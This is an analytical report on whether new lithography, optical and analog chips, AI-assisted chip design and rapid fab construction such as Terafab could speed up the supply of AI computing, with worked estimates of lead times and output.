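X-rays can print finer patterns, but each photon carries more energy. At a wavelength of 4 nanometres, a photon has 3.4 times the energy of an EUV photon, so the same energy arrives in 3.4 times fewer photons, and the random variation in their number is 1.8 times as large relative to the total. This variation contributes to random printing errors, which are already thought to be the main cause of lost yield at the 3 and 2 nanometre nodes, according to the head of technology at a measurement company quoted by Semiconductor Engineering. A brighter EUV source would help by supplying more photons.

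Cheaper wafers would have little direct effect on the price of AI chips. If a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 29 good dies, each die costs about $690, or 2% of the H100's $34,000 price. The larger effect would be on quantity. If a brighter source let each EUV machine expose twice as many wafers, and the other equipment kept up, existing plants could greatly increase their output. An observer who estimated that output by counting EUV machines would then underestimate the number of chips.

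Such a change would be hard to hide, because it requires accelerators, new masks and coatings, and long trials in a fab. It could also fail after heavy spending. IBM worked on X-ray lithography for years and installed an accelerator at its East Fishkill site around 1990, but conventional lithography kept improving and the industry never adopted the X-ray method. A new light source for existing machines would probably spread faster than Substrate's approach, since a chipmaker could keep more of its current process.

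### How much warning would there be?

Plenty of warning is most likely for devices that need new materials. They need decades of laboratory work, as earlier changes to the transistor did, and outsiders can follow that work through papers, funding rounds and tool orders. Developers also have to write software for the devices and often redesign their models.

GPUs keep improving while alternatives to them are being developed. A small optical chip recognised spoken vowels in 2017, and Lightmatter ran standard neural networks eight years later. At 40% a year, ordinary AI chips become about fifteen times as efficient in eight years. A laboratory device that starts with a fifteenfold advantage and takes eight years to become a product will have no advantage left when it arrives.

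Devices that standard fabs can make are the exception. Semiconductor Today's *Ceres emerges from stealth with $65m* reports that Ceres, a Californian start-up, announced on 8 December 2026 what it calls the first optical AI computing chips that ordinary chip manufacturing can produce. Ceres said it had already built a processor that handles 256-by-256 grids of numbers. It claims up to 100 times the efficiency of electronic processors, but GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) notes that the company named no system for comparison and gave no measurements for a complete machine.

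Such a chip could arrive with little warning, like any new design for existing fabs, but its gains would probably be limited. The analog designs closest to ordinary manufacturing might be three to seven times as efficient as digital hardware for part of the work, which equals three to six years of progress at 40% a year. The claimed gains of 25-fold and 10,000-fold are for devices that still need cold memory or a different kind of AI model.

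A forecaster might reasonably give less than a 5% chance that one of these technologies will supply a tenth of the world's new AI computing power by the end of 2030. Good results from ARIA's test of Lumai's servers would be a reason to raise that figure, especially if the test covered long answers and the whole system's electricity use.

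## Could AI or heavy spending shorten the lead times?

AI is already speeding up parts of chip design, and it could eventually bring a new chip on an existing process to market a year or more sooner. It would help much less with a chip that needs a new process and a new plant, because construction, machine building and wafer processing determine how long that takes. Heavy spending can shorten construction somewhat, but the scarcest machines come from suppliers that need years to expand.

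### Which stages can shrink

| Stage | Kind of work | What sets the floor | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | mostly thinking | simulation time, decisions about what customers will want | AI |
| Verification | mostly thinking | simulation time, faults that appear only in finished chips | AI |
| Process recipes | mostly thinking, between experiments | results from test wafers | AI, more test wafers |
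| Yield learning | mixed | repeated trips through the fab | AI, faster wafers |
| Wafer processing | mostly physical | machine time for many hundreds of steps | spare machines |
| Plant construction | mostly physical | labour, clean rooms, permits | larger crews, night shifts |
| Building EUV machines | mostly physical | ASML and its own suppliers | early orders, new factories |

Verification means checking a design for errors before anyone makes the chip.

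Wafer processing takes far longer than the minimum possible time because wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting. Building EUV machines faster would be harder. All their mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss, which would have to expand before ASML could build many more machines.

### What AI already does in chip design

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate a step in chip design. It arranges macros, the large blocks (mostly memory) that engineers position on a die before filling in the smaller circuits. A neural network places one macro at a time and gets a score at the end, which is lower for long wires, crowded wiring and tightly packed circuits. The network improves with practice and can apply what it has learned to a new chip. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it took under six hours to produce layouts as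 good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing software. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released and tested it on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old method of trial and error, usually did better than the rebuilt version. The group also found that Google's program started from a layout made by commercial software, which improved its results. Google's team replied that the San Diego group hadn't trained the program on other chips first, which AlphaChip depends on, and had used a twentieth as many processors to gather experience. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

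The critics have a good case that AlphaChip never clearly beat the best conventional software, but Google does use it. Google reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of a 2023 TPU and 25 blocks of its successor, with wires 3.2% and 6.2% shorter, respectively, than in human experts' layouts. If wires account for half of a chip's energy, as Lightmatter estimated, making them 6.2% shorter would save about 3% of the chip's energy, equal to roughly five weeks of progress at 40% a year.

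Nvidia has reported larger gains on narrower tasks. In 2022 it said AI had designed adders that were 25% smaller than those from conventional software and just as fast, and that the H100 contained nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits. Nvidia also redraws its library of basic circuits for each new manufacturing process. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said this had taken about ten people most of a year, but a program running on a couple of GPUs could now complete 92% of the library in a few days.

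#### Language models that write hardware

Engineers describe a chip in a hardware language, similar to a programming language, and software turns the description into circuits. Language models that write programs can therefore write chip descriptions. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved the computing blocks of Jalapeño, its first custom chip, and were finding gains in AMD's hardware. It also had them design a processor core from a written specification.

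OpenAI developed the Jalapeño chip with Broadcom and taped it out in about nine months, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis for investors. Huxiu adds that AI is cutting the usual design time of 18 to 24 months to under a year.

Nine months is fast, but AI may not be the main reason. Google's first TPU project took fifteen months in total, before such models existed. If making and installing the chips took four to six of those months, design took nine to eleven. Jalapeño is surely more complicated than that TPU, so AI probably helped. Broadcom's experience probably helped too, and we can't tell from the nine-month figure how much each contributed.

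AI agents still do poorly on harder tasks. In October 2026 Nvidia and ChipAgents, a start-up that sells design agents, released a chip-design benchmark on which the best agent, powered by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. The test is meant to be difficult, and AI scores on new benchmarks have often risen quickly. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the boldest sales claims, such as one start-up's claim, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, that it can cut design time from months to days.

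The established software companies Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell AI agents for chip design, but the agents still rely on older tools, according to Downing's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) describes seven agents that Synopsys planned to make generally available by the end of 2026. OpenAI and Synopsys are also building a model that can itself operate design software, according to Uko's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (2026).

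Better verification might save more time than writing design code faster. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens, only 14% of projects produced a chip that needed no correction after its first manufacturing run. A correction can require new masks and another three to five months of wafer processing. If each failure adds five months and AI halved the failure rate from 86% to 43%, the average project would finish about two months sooner.

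A shortage of training data may slow this progress. Chip companies keep most real designs private, as Huxiu notes, whereas programmers have published a great deal of ordinary code. In a ten-year research plan to which Mirhoseini contributed, Chen and colleagues call for open datasets, shared benchmarks and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification.

AI could also help companies design more chips. Huxiu says the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour and that about 53% of chip companies struggle to find engineers who know the advanced tools. If AI relieved that shortage, more companies could try unusual designs, and one of those designs might surprise forecasters.

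### Recipes and yield

AI can also help engineers choose settings for a manufacturing step. In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, a chip equipment maker, tested this with a simulated etching machine. Engineers and algorithms competed to find settings that would etch a hole of the right shape, and each trial cost money. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms working alone usually failed to reach it within the budget, but when the engineer did the early work and an algorithm did the fine tuning, the cost fell by about half.

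Those algorithms were much simpler than today's AI, so the saving may now be larger. But the contest covered only one of the many hundreds of steps in the process, and each trial in a fab uses a real wafer.

Yield learning depends even more on wafers, because engineers study each batch before changing the process. If each round has to wait for the last,

learning time = number of rounds × days per round

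Suppose a process needs six rounds of 120 days each, or 720 days. If AI diagnosed faults well enough that the process needed only four rounds, the total would fall to 480 days. Cutting each round to the 50 days that Rapidus hopes for would bring six rounds down to 300 days. With both improvements, the total would be 200 days. Real teams overlap their rounds, so they would save less. AI can still shorten the work, but teams would continue to need wafers.

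### Forethought's three feedback loops

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, or, with robots, build more chips. Forethought expects software progress to speed up first and most, followed by chip technology and then chip production.

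Part of the reason is that some improvements take longer than others to have an effect. Training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing a new chip technology into fabs and making a stock of chips takes many months, and building fabs takes years. Software work is also easier to automate, because it is done on computers and there is plenty of online data to learn from. Chip research and design, as Forethought defines them, are also done on computers, but the tasks are more varied and the data scarcer, while chip production is mostly physical work.

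Forethought also proposes measuring how sudden the change would be by the length of a transition period. The period starts when 1% more AI workers would speed up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human workers, and ends when they would speed it up nine tenths as much. Forethought thinks this could take anywhere from months to decades.

| Area | Assumption | Gain in computing per dollar | Speed-up of progress |
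|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI replaces the few hundred researchers at a leading company with millions | – | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | a specialised AI designs chips 100 times as fast as people | 1.5 to 4 times in one year | 2 to 4 times |
| Chip technology | AI finds a perfect GPU design | 10 to 100 times in two years | 4 to 14 times |
| Chip production | AI and robots build chips and fabs | – | probably the smallest |

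Forethought calls its software estimates very speculative. Its chip estimates come from interviews about chip design. The last two columns of the table don't quite match. If performance per dollar normally grows by 32% a year, a gain of 1.5 to 4 times in one year is 1.5 to 5 times the usual pace, and a gain of 10 to 100 times in two years is 4 to 8 times, so the table's figure of 14 looks too high.

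A hundredfold gain in two years would still be more than fourteen years ahead of trend, enough to pass AI Impacts' test for a discontinuity. Physics doesn't rule it out, but it would be very hard. GPUs already draw about as much power as their makers can cool, so a chip that did 100 times the work for the same price would need to be nearly 100 times as energy-efficient. A chip that much more efficient than Rubin would be within about a factor of three of the limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated for ordinary transistors. A better processor design also wouldn't make the memory or packaging cheaper.

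Forethought expects chip production to speed up the least, partly because companies may already have used up an easier source of growth, which is putting a larger share of existing chips into AI training. Once that share reaches 100%, they need more fabs to keep growing.

Forethought argues convincingly that software would probably improve first, before its two chip stages. A much more capable AI might then take on chip work and reduce some of the delays, so those stages could move faster than past lead times suggest. The main uncertainty is how well such an AI could predict a fab's behaviour without running experiments. An accurate simulation could replace many test wafers, but many yield problems come from contamination, worn parts or random printing errors, which engineers find by making wafers and measuring them. A few suppliers also control the hardest steps, so putting a much better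 process into use would still mean waiting for their machines.

### How much sooner a chip would arrive

Suppose preparing a chip design takes three years and making the first chips takes another six months. If AI halves the design time and the chip uses an existing process, the total falls from 3.5 years to 2.

If the chip needs a new process, it also has to wait for the plant. Suppose building the plant and ramping it up still takes four years, and that engineers can start designing r years after construction begins, when they have usable design rules. Then

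arrival = the later of 4 years and (r + design time + 0.5 years)

| Situation | Three-year design | AI-assisted design | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing process | 3.5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| New process, design starts with the plant (r = 0) | 4 years | 4 years | none |
| New process, design starts a year later (r = 1) | 4.5 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| New process, construction waits for the finished design | 7 years | 5.5 years | 1.5 years |

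Foundries rarely wait for a finished design, so the middle two rows are the most realistic. AI would then bring the chip forward by six months or less.

Faster design could still make a chip better suited to its work, even if the chip arrived no sooner. If the plant takes four years to build, a team that needs three years to design the chip has to start within six months of the start of construction. A team that needs 18 months can wait two years and design for more recent AI models. The chip's arrival date would be as predictable as before, but its performance would be harder to predict.

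### Terafab as a test of money and urgency

Terafab, which Tesla and SpaceX are planning in Texas, is the boldest current attempt to build a chip plant faster than usual. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, launched it in March 2026 because he thought existing chipmakers couldn't expand fast enough. SpaceX (2026) told investors in August that it had $100 billion in cash and similar assets and had invested $18.4 billion in the previous quarter, mostly in AI computing. But Musk has no background in chipmaking and a record of promising too much, as Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) points out.

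The project has two parts. Tesla is building a research fab in Austin for about $3 billion. Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026) says the fab will make only a few thousand wafers a month and test new processes. SpaceX is responsible for the much larger production plant in Grimes County.

| Date | Event or plan |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Intel joins the project, and Tesla breaks ground on the research fab |
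| August 2026 | the companies choose Grimes County and put the first phase at $16.8 billion |
| Late 2026 or early 2027 | planned first small batches from the research fab |
| December 2026 to December 2028 | construction period in an agreement with Texas |
| Third or fourth quarter of 2028 | Musk's target for volume production |
| After 2032 | target of 1 million wafers a month |

*Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* (Peddie) describes the plan for small batches. If the research fab met that plan, Tesla would have gone from groundbreaking to working chips in about a year, which would be remarkably fast. In late September, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reported that builders in Texas had poured concrete foundations and were still clearing land.

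Musk gave the 2028 target for the large plant in October, calling the schedule "very aggressive" and saying it had "big error bars", according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). The companies would have 22 to 29 months to build the plant and start volume production, counting from the August announcement or from the construction period agreed with Texas.

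#### TSMC's reply

In April, TSMC's C.C. Wei responded to Musk that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, quotes him as adding "No shortcuts". On Nenni's account, Terafab might start production in late 2028 but wouldn't reach full output until between 2029 and 2031. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) reports the same remarks but says the extra one to two years are needed just to begin mass production, in which case Terafab couldn't start before the second half of 2029.

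TSMC has built plants nearly as fast as Musk's target, so the target isn't physically impossible. TSMC broke ground on a fab in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production there in the second quarter of 2020, about 27 months later, on N5, then its newest process. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chip, took 32 months from the start of construction in April 2022 to production in December 2024, with crews working around the clock. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years.

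Those cases suggest that urgency can save about a year on construction. But TSMC already had skilled engineers and suppliers, and in Tainan it had spent years developing the process before the building was ready. SpaceX would have to match TSMC's best schedule on its first attempt.

#### A process that isn't ready

Terafab depends on Intel for its manufacturing process. Musk told investors in April that it would use Intel's 14A, which he described as "not yet totally complete", according to Tom's Hardware. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026) says Intel has scheduled risk production for 2028 and high-volume manufacturing for 2029. If Terafab met Musk's target with 14A, it would make 14A chips in volume before Intel did. An older process would make the date easier to meet, but the chips would be less advanced.

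Making masks, logic chips, memory and packages in one building, as Musk plans to do at Terafab, would save relatively little time, because masks take only about a week and a half while a wafer takes months. The single building is still Musk's best argument for moving faster. He says it will create an "incredibly fast recursive loop" for improving designs, according to Manufacturing Dive. The research fab could gain more by leaving some machines idle so that test wafers don't have to queue.

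#### What the money would buy

The first phase's budget of $16.8 billion looks small for the 100,000 wafers a month that Musk has spoken of starting with. At the roughly $800,000 per wafer of monthly capacity that TSMC planned to spend in Arizona in 2022, it would pay for about 21,000 wafers a month. Capacity for 100,000 would cost around $80 billion, which is consistent with county filings that estimate $55 billion for the initial phases and up to $119 billion for the whole site.

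The long-term goal needs even more equipment. Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to make 1 million wafers a month after 2032, including about 700,000 for memory and more than 300,000 for logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. If ten EUV machines support 15,000 logic wafers a month, as on TSMC's N3, 300,000 a month would need 200 machines, compared with the 44 that ASML sold in 2024.

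Memory gets a large share because Musk sees it as the main shortage. He told SpaceX's investors that memory output was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. If both rates lasted three years, demand would grow 27-fold and supply only 1.7-fold. The figures are rough, and rising prices would probably curb demand well before then, but the expected shortage explains why he doesn't want to rely on existing memory makers.

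Even a million wafers a month would fall far short of Musk's goal of making a terawatt of AI chips a year. With 29 good dies per wafer, two dies per chip and 2,000 watts per chip, 300,000 logic wafers a month would make

300,000 × 12 × 29 ÷ 2 × 2,000 watts = 104 billion watts

or about a tenth of a terawatt a year. With perfect yield it would be a little under a quarter.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports Musk's statement that ASML and other suppliers have sped up their shipments to Terafab. Terafab has also asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. If suppliers meet such requests by moving Terafab ahead of other customers, Terafab's chips will come sooner, but those customers' chips will be delayed. Total chip output rises faster only if the suppliers build more machines.

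SpaceX's formal commitments are much more cautious than Musk's announcements. In a May 2026 filing with US regulators, SpaceX described Terafab as in the "very early stages" and said neither Tesla nor Intel had to remain in the project. A tax agreement with Grimes County requires SpaceX to invest only $5 billion by the end of 2030. In August, Musk said SpaceX would build its AI computing exclusively with Nvidia's chips, so its near-term plans don't depend on Terafab.

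If the large plant took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, it would begin volume production in the first half of 2030. A forecaster might give about a 5% chance that it will make advanced chips in commercial quantities by the end of 2028. Rows of EUV machines inside the building by the end of 2027 would be a good reason to raise that estimate.
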